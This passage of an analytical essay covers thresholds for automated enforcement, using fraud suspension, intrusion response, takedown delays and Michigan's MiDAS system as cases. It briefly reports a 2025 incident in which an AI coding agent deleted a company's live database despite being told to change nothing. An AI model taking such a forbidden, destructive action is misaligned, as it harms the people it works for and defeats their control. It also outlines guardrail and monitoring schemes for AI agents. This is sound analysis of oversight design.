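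Setting B is better than setting C only if suspension prevents more than about 90% of the harm. Below about 29%, B is worse than having no system. C is better than no system down to about 4%, because it suspends so few honest customers.

The statistics that operators usually watch don't measure how much harm suspension prevents. Setting B has a detection rate of 70% and a precision of 41% whether suspension stops all of the fraud or none of it. If fraudsters learned to empty accounts faster, a company's system could therefore go from useful to harmful without any change in either figure.

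Under the formula, the company can also reduce harm by making suspension more effective. Suppose it is at setting C and suspension is 50% effective. Moving to setting B would prevent another 100,000 of fraud but cost honest customers about 180,000. Raising effectiveness from 50% to 70%, perhaps by freezing outgoing payments sooner, would prevent the same 100,000 without any more wrongful suspensions. This is the better choice as long as it costs less than 100,000 a month.

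### Attacks that are not worth stopping

Around 2002, Lee, Fan and colleagues built partial effectiveness into a cost model for computer security. Their paper, *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost, in relative units. An attack in which an outsider takes full control of a computer has a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 60. Breaking into an ordinary user's account in several steps has a damage cost of 50 and a response cost of 40. A simple scan for weak points has a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5, so the system should record it without responding.

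The total cost of responding to a real attack is the response cost plus the damage already done. For a false alarm, it is the response cost plus a penalty for disrupting a legitimate user. The penalty can be as large as the damage from an attack that knocks the service offline, since the user loses access either way. In the general rule, *H* is the damage cost, *s* is the response cost, *C* is the response cost plus the penalty, and *e* is the share of the damage still to come.

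Their system responds whenever the full damage cost is at least as large as the response cost. This test assumes that the detector's verdict is correct and deliberately assumes the worst about the damage, so it can recommend a response that comes too late to prevent enough damage to justify its cost. Suppose the intruder in the user's account has already done 60% of the damage. The response costs 40 and prevents only 20. The system still responds because the full damage cost, 50, is more than 40, and the total loss is 70 instead of the 50 it would be without a response. For this type of attack, responding stops being worthwhile once a fifth of the damage is done.

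The researchers tested the model on traffic from a simulated military network with attacks added over seven weeks. Ignoring every attack would have cost 38,256 units. Responding to every detected attack cost between 27,105 and 28,255, depending on the detector. The total fell to between 24,646 and 25,776 when the system responded only to attacks whose damage was at least as large as the response cost. Each detector made the same errors under both policies, so this further saving came entirely from not responding to some detected attacks.

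Even a perfect detector would have left a cost of 24,046 in the test, or 63% of the cost of ignoring every attack. This floor consists of the cost of responding and the damage from attacks not worth stopping. The figure is optimistic because the test assumed that a correct response prevents all of the damage. The researchers also caution that their results depend on the mix of attacks in the data.

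### Acting too late

Delay is the most obvious reason for low effectiveness. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used 2024 records from a public database where platforms in the European Union report their moderation decisions. They estimated that illegal content stayed up for an average of about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. They call these estimates optimistic because their method gives little weight to the longest delays.

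They then simulated how posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts modelled on Twitter. Every illegal post was eventually removed, so the fall in harm compared with a network without removals directly estimates *e*. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it eliminated 95% to 100% of the harm on every measure they used. When it took an average of one day, it cut views of illegal content and the number of people who saw it by only about 60%. When the average exceeded 46 days, removal prevented almost none of the harm.

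These percentages come from a model that assumes users find illegal posts exactly as appealing as legal ones. If real users find them more appealing, delay does more damage than the model suggests. The measured delays may not be typical, since platforms label less than 1% of the content they act against as illegal and the rest as breaking their own rules. *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content* (Rizoiu and Schneider, 2023) reports a similar result from a different model, in which each harmful post leads to others. In that model, removal after 24 hours could still prevent up to half of these further posts. By either estimate, waiting a day loses a large part of the benefit but not all of it.

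Skipping human review shortens only part of the delay in removing a post. Most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between a notification and their response, so Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone notices the post. They also warn that faster removal can mean more mistakes. Before choosing a speed, the operator should compare any gain in effectiveness with any loss of accuracy, measuring both in money or harm.

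Phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, do most of their damage early. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that 75% of victims may visit a site before browsers' blocklists list it. If so, a blocklist that eventually included every phishing site would prevent at most a quarter of the visits. With the payment company's costs, an effectiveness of 25% would put the threshold at 44%. Removing domain names takes longer. The study found that they were deregistered about 11.5 days after detection on average.

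Delay can also make the action less likely to work. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* followed 3,723 people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. The first shock ended the deadly rhythm in 93% of patients shocked within six minutes of the emergency call, and that share fell as the delay grew, to 75% among those who waited longest. Patients who waited longer may have differed in other ways, but the pattern supports building defibrillators that can act without waiting for a doctor.

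### New identities and substitutes

Even fast action can prevent little harm if the person carries on elsewhere. The best evidence comes from police work, where investigators chose the targets, but an automatic system faces the same problem of how targets respond. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a campaign against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. Police seized 49 web addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023.

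More than half of the sites from the first wave came back under new addresses, after a median of one day. All of the sites from the second wave returned, after a median of two days. But the new addresses had 80% to 90% less traffic than the old ones.

The seizures reduced attacks much less than traffic to the returning sites would suggest. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, the second had little effect, and the overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most. The first wave had taken down about half of the services then operating, which left customers plenty of alternatives, and earlier seizures had also sent customers to rival sites. The campaign still did some good that a count of attacks over a few weeks might not capture. Discussions in online forums suggest that users felt less safe and that some operators left the market.

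We can combine delay and displacement in a simple estimate:

*e* = (share of the harm still to come) × (share of that harm that does not resume elsewhere)

Suppose a fraudster has done 30% of the harm before the suspension, and 60% of the rest still happens through new accounts. Effectiveness is then 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. Neither problem alone would make setting B worse than having no system, but together they make it slightly worse.

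Operators can miss displacement if they measure harm account by account. A suspended account does no further harm, so each suspension looks like a success, even if the fraudster opens another account that is recorded as an unrelated case. A better measure compares total fraud with the fraud that would have occurred without suspensions. An AI misuse filter can likewise seem to prevent more harm than it does if users can get the same answer from another model.

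### Can a severe harm justify acting on weak evidence?

With no side cost, the threshold depends on the product *eH*, so a very large *H* can make up for a very small *e*. This partly supports the view that effectiveness hardly matters when the harm is terrible enough. If a case could kill many people, even a small chance of preventing those deaths seems worth a few mistakes.

Suppose each harmful account would do 1,000,000 in harm instead of 1,000, with everything else in the example unchanged. The table shows the best setting as the action becomes less effective.

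| Effectiveness | Harm prevented per correct action | Threshold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2% | A |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 17% | B |
| 0.01% | 100 | 67% | C |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95% | None of the three |

At 1% effectiveness, the objection is right. The company should choose setting A and suspend about eleven honest customers for every fraudster, because each correct suspension prevents 10,000 in harm. But more than 99% of the harm would remain, so any other measure that could prevent even a few percent of it would do more good than any change in the threshold.

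The objection fails when the action prevents nothing. If a determined person can get the same result just as easily elsewhere, *e* is zero, and so is *eH*, however large *H* is. The objection can also fail when the most dangerous people are the hardest to stop. Suppose one group would do ten times as much harm as another, but acting prevents only a tenth as large a share of that harm. *eH* is then the same for both groups, and so is the threshold. Whether this happens in a given field needs to be checked, but it would be rash to assume that acting works as well against the worst offenders as against ordinary ones.

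Side effects that grow with the harm cause a different problem. Suppose acting prevents 5% of the harm *H* but also alerts the attacker, who then does 6% more. Acting then adds more harm than it prevents, and the net increase grows in proportion to *H*, so the system should never act, however large *H* is.

Doctors seem to consider the harm of treatment as well as the severity of the disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat for malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable. For a suspicious lesion in the lung, they want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy. Lung cancer kills too, but chemotherapy is very toxic, so giving it by mistake does far more damage than treating for malaria by mistake.

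Even when a severe harm justifies a low threshold, the best setting depends heavily on how effective acting is, which is hard to estimate. In the table, the best choice moves from setting A to setting B when effectiveness falls from 1% to 0.1%. Few operators could tell those two figures apart, yet A would suspend about 9,000 more honest customers a month than B.

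## How does it matter whether the action can be undone?

So far *C*, the cost of a wrongful action, has been one fixed number. If someone can undo the action, its cost depends on how soon the mistake comes to light, and on whether it ever does. We can split it into two parts:

*C* = temporary + (1 − *r*) × permanent

The temporary part is what the person loses before somebody corrects the mistake, so it grows with the time the correction takes. The permanent part is what the person loses if nobody ever finds and corrects the mistake, and *r* is the probability that somebody does.

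Suppose a wrongly suspended customer of the payment company loses 10 for each day of waiting, and another 600 if the account is never reinstated. If the company answers appeals in two days and reinstates 70% of the honest customers it suspended, *C* is 20 + 0.3 × 600, or 200, as in the earlier examples. The table shows the results for other arrangements, assuming *H* is 1,000 and a suspension prevents all of the harm.

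| Appeal | Wait | Mistakes corrected | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0% | 600 | 38% |
| Nominal | 30 days | 5% | 870 | 47% |
| Working | 2 days | 70% | 200 | 17% |
| Fast and thorough | 1 day | 95% | 40 | 4% |

A working appeal lowers the threshold a great deal, so the company can stop more fraud, but a nominal one raises it because customers wait a month before they give up and go elsewhere. Even if customers got an immediate answer from the nominal appeal, the threshold would fall only from 38% to 36%.

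A company that treats its appeal form as proof that mistakes cost little can end up worse off than if it had no system. If it stays at setting B because it believes *C* is 200, when the true figure is 870, it loses about 1.17 million a month, compared with 1 million with no system.

The probability *r* covers everyone the system wrongly suspended, including people who never appeal. If 20% of those wrongly suspended appeal and 90% of their appeals succeed, *r* is 18%. A deadline can also reduce *r* to zero, as when a recipient notices a mistake after Microsoft 365's 30-day quarantine has ended. Fraudsters can appeal too. If the company lets a tenth of them back in and they do their full harm, effectiveness falls from 100% to 90% and the threshold in the third row rises from 17% to 18%.

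### What an undo restores

"Temporary" is a slightly misleading name. A shop whose account is suspended in the week before Christmas never gets those sales back, even if the company reinstates it in January. The loss belongs in the temporary part because the shop suffers it whether or not the correction comes. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes, and that the concept remains poorly defined. The formula avoids some of this difficulty because it uses how much a person loses before a correction and without one, so nobody has to sort actions into reversible and irreversible ones.

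Someone still has to test what an undo restores. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, did this for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. In one experiment, an agent changed a small text file, a second writer then made a legitimate change, and the researchers undid the agent's edit by restoring a saved copy. This erased the second writer's work every time. A more careful method, which removed only the agent's edit, kept the later work if the two edits were in different paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged.

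The same action can also be reversible in one setting and permanent in another. When the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, an unsaved draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich text editor came back in none of them. These were small tests on made-up files, so they don't show how often recovery fails in general, but they support the conclusion that having an undo command is "insufficient justification for autonomy". Waghmare and Sufi say exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. Suspending a shop fails the last condition if its customers have already received a fraud warning.

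### Acting now or acting later

The threshold formula compares acting with doing nothing, but often the system could also wait for more evidence. In those cases, an irreversible action has to be better than waiting too.

This idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows what the land is worth undeveloped. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short version of the argument with two periods. Developing the land now settles the matter for both periods. Preserving it now leaves the choice open until the second period, when the owner knows more. The advantage of choosing with that knowledge is called option value:

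option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E is the expected value, and the terms in brackets are the benefits in the second period. The first expression is what the owner can expect if he learns the facts before choosing, and the second is what he can expect if he chooses based on today's averages. Option value is never negative, because an owner who learns the facts can still make the choice he would have made without them. It does not depend on the owner disliking risk. But it is zero if the owner learns nothing by waiting, as Fisher stresses.

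Suppose the payment company can delete an account, which prevents all further fraud but permanently destroys records that an honest customer needs. *C* is 2,000 and *H* is 1,000, so the ordinary threshold is two-thirds. If an account has an 80% probability of being fraudulent, deleting it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 2,000, or 400, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1,000, or 800, so deletion passes the test.

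Now suppose that a bank will report tomorrow whether the account is fraudulent, and that a fraudster would do 20% of the harm before then. If the company waits and deletes the account only when the report confirms fraud, it expects to lose 0.8 × 200, or 160. That is 240 less than it expects to lose by deleting the account today.

The option value here is larger than 240. If the company waited a day and learned nothing, it would still do best to delete the account tomorrow, and its total expected loss would be 560. The report reduces that loss to 160, so the report is worth 400. To get it, the company must accept the 160 of fraud that it expects during the day.

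The report does not need to be perfect. If it were right nine times in ten, whether or not the account was fraudulent, the expected loss from waiting would be 264:

- 160 from fraud during the day
- 40 from honest accounts that the company deletes because of a wrong report
- 64 from fraudsters whom a wrong report clears

Waiting would still beat deleting today. With a worthless report, waiting would be 160 worse.

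When the evidence to come is conclusive, there is a simple formula for the new threshold. Let *d* be the share of the harm that happens during the wait. Deleting now has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C* and waiting has one of *pdH*, so deleting now is better only when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *dH*)

This is the formula for a partly effective action, with *d* in place of *e*, because acting today instead of tomorrow can prevent only the harm that would happen today. In the example, the threshold rises from 67% to 91%. It would be 98% if only 5% of the harm came during the wait.

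The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, also concludes that immediate development has to be better than waiting, which is a stricter test than being better than permanent preservation. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher confirm that the original result holds for all-or-nothing choices and defend it for choices of degree, such as how much land to develop. They find exceptions, but describe them as somewhat special and probably of little practical importance.

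It is harder to say how large option value is in practice. The OECD found few estimates. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values accurately.

### Missed harm can be permanent too

The harm from not acting can be just as permanent as the harm from acting wrongly. A customer may never recover stolen money, for example, so the argument for waiting does not necessarily favour caution about acting.

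Economists met the same objection in climate policy. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) points out that a government cannot recover the money it spends by adopting a policy too early or undo the environmental damage it allows by adopting one too late, so the two irreversibilities work in opposite directions.

In Pindyck's example, ending the emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion and brings expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so doing it now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But in ten years the government will learn whether the pollution is more or less harmful than expected, and once this is taken into account, waiting is better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million. Part of that change arises because a pollutant that stays longer does more damage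 in total.

He also considers a policy that the government can cancel after ten years, recovering part of its cost. If it can recover 90%, acting now is better by $98 million, even with the original rate of decay. Acting now is better only if the government can recover more than about 75%. Below 62.5%, the government would never choose to cancel, so the right to cancel is worth nothing. Similarly, a right to appeal has little value if appeals correct only 5% of mistakes.

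When acting and not acting both have irreversible effects, which one to favor depends on the numbers. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports a result by Charles Kolstad that in this case uncertainty can either raise or lower the best initial level of emissions.

If a bank can recover some of the stolen money, the payment company can divide *H* into a temporary and a permanent part, as it does with *C*. If fraudsters can empty an account within an hour, *d* is close to 100% and the threshold for deleting an account immediately returns to two-thirds. Irreversibility can increase the harm from either error, so it gives no general reason to act or to wait.

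### Choosing among several actions

A system rarely has to choose between a drastic action and none. Suppose the payment company has three, and *H* is 1,000 as before.

| Action | Effectiveness | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a payment | 60% | 5 |
| Suspend the account | 90% | 200 |
| Delete the account | 100% | 2,000 |

The expected loss from an action is *p*(1 − *e*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*C*, with that action's own *e* and *C*. To find where a stronger action becomes better than a milder one, we set their expected losses equal. The stronger action is better when

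*p* > (*C*₂ − *C*₁) ÷ [(*C*₂ − *C*₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁)*H*]

where 1 is the milder action and 2 the stronger. Holding a payment beats doing nothing when *p* is above 5 ÷ 605, or about 0.008. Suspension beats holding above 195 ÷ 495, or about 0.39. Deletion beats suspension above 1,800 ÷ 1,900, or about 0.95. The table gives the expected losses at four probabilities.

| Probability of fraud | Do nothing | Hold | Suspend | Delete | Best |
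|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 7 | 200 | 1,990 | Do nothing |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 190 | 1,800 | Hold |
| 60% | 600 | 242 | 140 | 800 | Suspend |
| 97% | 970 | 388 | 103 | 60 | Delete |

Having a milder alternative raises the threshold for a drastic action. If the company could only delete accounts, it should delete those with a probability of fraud above 67%. If it can suspend them instead, deletion prevents only another 100 of fraud when the customer is a fraudster, but does another 1,800 in harm when the customer is honest. Similarly, suspension is better than doing nothing from about 18%, but holding a payment is better than suspension up to 39%.

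Some actions are never the best choice, whatever the probability. Suspension would be one of them if it prevented less than about 64% of the harm. The company should then hold payments at probabilities up to about 83% and delete accounts above that.

Holding payments also reduces the expected loss from waiting for evidence. In the example with the bank's report, waiting a day had an expected loss of 160, which falls to 65 if holding payments prevents 60% of that day's fraud. A hold both limits the harm and lets the company decide later, which neither deletion nor doing nothing can do. The 95% threshold for deletion is therefore too low whenever better evidence is coming, since the company can suspend the account first and delete it later.

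Recent proposals for AI systems use similar escalating steps. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends first warning the user of a chatbot, then adding friction such as extra confirmations, then switching to a more conservative model, and ending the session only if the risk persists. *CENTRY* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a monitoring system detects a possible problem with the data that an AI model retrieves. Above a first threshold, the system disables the doubtful source. Above 90%, it also requires two approved sources to agree before the model may give a confident answer. In the example, the estimated probability of a problem is 97.7%, so the system takes the stronger step. *CENTRY* justifies acting before anyone knows whether the model's answer was wrong partly by pointing out that the step can be undone. It assumes the 90% threshold rather than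 deriving it from how much harm each kind of error would do.

An operator that cannot estimate how much harm each error does can set a limit on errors instead. *MultiRisk* (2025) extends this approach to several automatic responses. Each response has its own score, threshold and limit on the harm it may cause, and the method searches for the thresholds that perform best within all of the limits.

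### When mild actions look too cheap

At a threshold of 0.8%, more than 99 in 100 of the least certain holds fall on honest customers. The formula sets the threshold this low because each hold does little harm. A small error in estimating that harm adds up to a large one because the system places so many holds.

Suppose the company holds payments on 30,000 accounts a month and 1% of those accounts are fraudulent. The holds prevent 180,000 of fraud and do 148,500 of harm to honest customers, a net gain of 31,500. If the harm to each honest customer is actually 7 instead of 5, the holds do about 28,000 more harm than good. Any company would struggle to measure the annoyance of a delayed payment precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

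A hold is also likely to do more harm when it is repeated. A classifier tends to react to the same features every time, so many of the 29,700 honest customers may be the same people each month. The formula puts the loss to someone with twelve held payments in a year at 60. If that person misses a rent payment or closes their account after the fourth hold, the actual loss is much higher. The company should estimate the loss from a year of holds on the same person, and raise the threshold for people whose payments it has recently held and cleared.

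Asking a person for permission is another mild action whose burden accumulates with repetition. Waghmare and Sufi counted how often their system would have paused to ask in recorded runs of AI agents. In all 29 attacks that they could trace to a specific action, the system would have asked before that action. A simpler rule that asked before any change to data would have done so in 18. But their system would also have asked 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. The simpler rule was almost as intrusive. Because they replayed old records, they could not see whether users would have read the prompts or just clicked through them.

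A mild action can also become severe if it is forgotten. A hold that lasts until someone reviews it is effectively a suspension if nobody does. Automatic expiry prevents this, and a limit on the number of holds stops a faulty classifier from imposing them on everyone at once. The operator can estimate how many holds were wrong, including those nobody complained about, by checking a random sample afterwards.

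### Ranking actions for automation

These safeguards also appear in a framework that Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes for deciding which computer security tasks AI may carry out by itself. It rates each action on five criteria:

- consequence, or how severe the harm is if the action is wrong
- reversibility, or whether and how quickly someone can undo it
- time-criticality, or how long the decision can wait compared with the time a competent person needs to review it
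- verifiability, or whether an independent check exists
- adversarial exposure, or whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important factor in deciding whether an action can run without supervision, because it "converts an error into a cost". An action may run unsupervised if it can be undone automatically and quickly, a mistake would do little harm, a good independent check exists and attackers have little influence, as with sorting security alerts.

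When there is no time for review, the system may still act by itself if the action is easy to undo or easy to check. A person sets the limits in advance, and only a person may widen them. A person can also stop the system at any time and inspects a sample of its actions afterwards. The system may block a suspicious source of traffic if the block expires automatically. It may cut an important computer off from the network if the operator has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise, a person must approve the disconnection first.

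The main example in favour of putting reversibility first is from 2025, when an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite being told to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a snapshot, so having a recoverable system protected it when the instruction did not. This is one case, and the article, which describes itself as conceptual, proposes its framework without reporting any new experiment. It states four hypotheses that others could test. One is that when there are very many automatic actions, checking a sample of them catches more errors than approving each one. Testing the four hypotheses would not show whether ranking actions mainly by reversibility leads to less harm than another ranking.

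The cost formulas partly support the ranking, since a high chance of correction lowers *C* and with it the threshold. But none of the five criteria measures *H*, the harm from failing to act. Time-criticality covers how soon a decision is needed, not how much harm would result from missing it. A defibrillator would score badly on the top-ranked criterion because nobody can undo its shock, yet few people would want it to wait for approval. Ghanem limits the framework to software security and says that physical systems would need separate treatment, but failing to act can cause permanent harm in software too, for instance when an intruder copies private files.

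Reversibility is also harder to rate than the framework suggests. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools used by AI agents into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI model and reached a final class for 148 tools. He kept the original class for 75 and judged the action harder to undo for 67. Some of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders had already seen the result. An operator that automates every action it labels reversible could therefore be automating many that a second review would rate as harder to undo.

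## What does a wrongful action cost, and who bears it?

The payment company's choice between settings B and C depended on whether a wrongful suspension costs more or less than about 222, and the figure of 200 was only an assumption. To replace it with an estimate, the company has to add up losses that fall on several people, many of which never appear in its own accounts.

### What goes into *C*

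The most obvious harm is to the suspended customer, who loses access to the account until the company corrects the mistake, or permanently if it never does. Correcting the mistake also takes time, both for the customer who fills in forms and waits on the phone and for the staff who handle the complaint. A customer who gets the account back may still trust the company less and take some business elsewhere.

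The last part of the cost falls on people the system never acted against. If honest customers hear about wrongful suspensions, some will avoid legitimate activity for fear of being suspended too. Suppose 500 of the company's 999,000 honest customers leave each month for this reason, and each departure costs 100 in total. At setting B, which produces 999 wrongful suspensions, these departures add about 50 to the cost of each suspension. This raises *C* from 200 to 250, which makes setting C cheaper.

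That calculation depends on fear growing with the number of mistakes. If fear comes from one notorious case, halving the number of mistakes may hardly reduce it. The loss then results from running the system at all, so it is a reason against having the system but is little help in deciding where to set the threshold.

The cost of wrongly declined card payments should be among the easier ones to measure, since the bank knows the amount and can often see whether the customer paid another way. But many widely quoted figures come from companies that sell fraud-detection tools and benefit from a large number. Adding up the value of all declined purchases also overstates the loss, because the shop loses nothing when a customer pays with another card a minute later. Elkan's $20 cost for refusing a legitimate payment was an illustration. To estimate the loss properly, researchers would have to follow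 refused customers for some months and compare their spending with that of similar customers whose payments went through.

### Google's suspended developer

The developer whose account Google wrongly disabled in November 2026 got it back within a day, and it was a secondary account, so his direct loss was probably small. Most of the harm came from other people's reactions. Sharma reports that Google suspended the account while he was completing an identity check for Antigravity, its AI coding app. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI. The programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered a Google model again, and others suggested opening a throwaway account before trying one. These posts were written in anger, and nobody has measured how many people acted on them.

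Google said the cause was its checks for hijacked accounts and was unrelated to AI use. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed this. The company said it was working to reduce false positives and promised to use text-message verification much more widely, so that more people could restore their accounts themselves. In the correction formula, that would shorten the wait and raise the chance of a correction.

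On 1 December, Google changed Antigravity's terms as well. Sharma (2026) explains in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that users who break the rules can now lose access only to Antigravity, not to the rest of their Google account, and that they can appeal. The old terms had mentioned suspending "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts", which left developers unsure how far a suspension could reach.

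Limiting an action to one service is a good way to lower *C*, because a single mistake does more harm when more depends on one account. A second developer complained that same weekend that Google froze his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income, which in turn led to his YouTube channel being suspended from earning money. But the new terms would not have prevented the original suspension, because they cover rule-breaking and the mistake came from the hijacking checks. Action against suspected hijacking is harder to limit to one service, since a thief who controls an account can reach everything in it.

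### When the operator counts only its own losses

A company that sets its threshold to minimise its own losses will usually choose a different threshold than if it counted everyone's losses. Whether that threshold is too high or too low depends on which losses fall on outsiders.

Suppose first that the payment company reimburses all fraud, so it bears the full 1,000 cost of each missed case. A wrongful suspension costs 200, of which the company bears 20 and the customer bears 180. If the company counts only its own costs, it will set the threshold at 20 ÷ 1,020, or 2%, when the right threshold is 17%.

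Now suppose the company runs a marketplace and does not reimburse buyers for fraud. It bears 30 of every 1,000 lost to fraud, but the full 200 cost of a wrongful suspension, because it loses the seller's fees. Its own threshold is therefore 200 ÷ 230, or 87%.

| Monthly losses | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C | No system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 2,098,000 | 499,800 | 519,980 | 1,000,000 |
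| The company's, if it reimburses fraud | 299,800 | 319,980 | 501,998 | 1,000,000 |
| The company's, if buyers bear the fraud | 2,001,000 | 208,800 | 34,980 | 30,000 |

In the first case, the company chooses setting A, which saves it about 20,000 a month compared with setting B but costs honest customers another 1.6 million. In the second case, the company does best with no system. Switching off setting C saves it about 5,000 a month but costs buyers 485,000.

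An operator that bears a tenth of the cost of wrongful action and a tenth of the cost of residual harm would still choose the right threshold, because the ratio between the two costs is unchanged. But it might well spend too little on improving the classifier, because it would get only a tenth of the benefit.

### Michigan's fraud computer

Michigan's unemployment agency could make money from its mistakes. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly, rule on their guilt and collect the debt.

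The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how MiDAS worked. It used fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, with no learned classifier or score. When an employer's wage records did not fit a person's claim, the system sent the person a questionnaire. The rules treated anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, as having committed intentional fraud. They did the same to anyone who ticked certain answers, even if the person also stated that they had not given false information on purpose. The rules did not distinguish lies from mistakes, and the questionnaire did not warn people that failing to answer would count against them.

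Claimants had to repay the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If 30 days passed without an appeal, the system issued a demand for payment, then intercepted tax refunds, and the agency garnished wages if that was not enough. One plaintiff was billed $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. The University of Michigan's *Built by humans ruled by computers* (2019) describes a man who supposedly received $4,300 too much. MiDAS calculated his debt as about $22,000 and seized more than $10,000.

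Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and that the agency's funds grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. Some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. A wrongful finding that nobody challenged brought the agency money. This breaks Elkan's first condition for a reasonable cost matrix, that a false positive must cost more than a true negative, so accusing everyone would have maximised the agency's revenue.

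That does not prove that officials reasoned this way, but some of the advice they received is consistent with it. According to the court, a consulting firm urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the punishment seemed too harsh. That hesitation had been one of the few ways the claimants' losses influenced the decision. The firm also recommended that an examiner review the computer's proposed decisions, which would have avoided findings made by the computer alone.

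The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud penalty from the period and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. The 93% figure also cited for the computer's findings comes from an earlier state review, which covered a little over half as many computer-only cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported on that review in January 2017.

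In most of the 44,000 reversed cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so they owed the overpayment but not the penalty. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributed 72% of the reversals in those cases to the practice of averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who started a job in March could therefore appear to have been working in January. After the US Department of Labor disallowed this practice, the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often difficult to get. Some of the reversals may therefore have cleared people who did lie.

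Even with that allowance, the penalties are hard to defend. If 15% of the computer's findings were correct, they did more good than harm only if a missed fraud was almost six times as bad as a wrongful finding. But a person wrongly found to have committed fraud could owe the disputed amount plus up to four times that amount in penalties. For those who paid in full, the wrongful finding was several times worse than the fraud would have been for the state. Many people paid nothing before the reversal, and only 13% of reversed cases in the interim report led to a refund. The others had still spent months or years with a fraud finding and a large debt against their names.

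The state stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. By August 2017 it had begun refunding $20.8 million and, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A class action took much longer. The state agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022), and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The settlement covered about 3,200 people, according to Bridge Michigan, for an average of about $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said that all of them would get back more than they had lost.

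The group was small because a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court excluded anyone whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015. By that date, MiDAS had been making findings for about 17 months. The operator eventually bore some of the cost, but too late to influence how the system worked while it was running.

### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

In Michigan, the share of decisions overturned on appeal, a figure operators often cite, would have greatly understated the error rate. Appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while 62,784 were never appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, counting successful appeals would have given an error rate of 7%. According to the later review, the rate was between 65% and 72%, depending on how many appeals were justified. At best, appeals had corrected about a tenth of the mistakes.

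People had good reasons for not appealing. According to the court, errors in notifying claimants meant that many did not learn of the finding until after the deadline. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. One plaintiff said her notice went to an old address.

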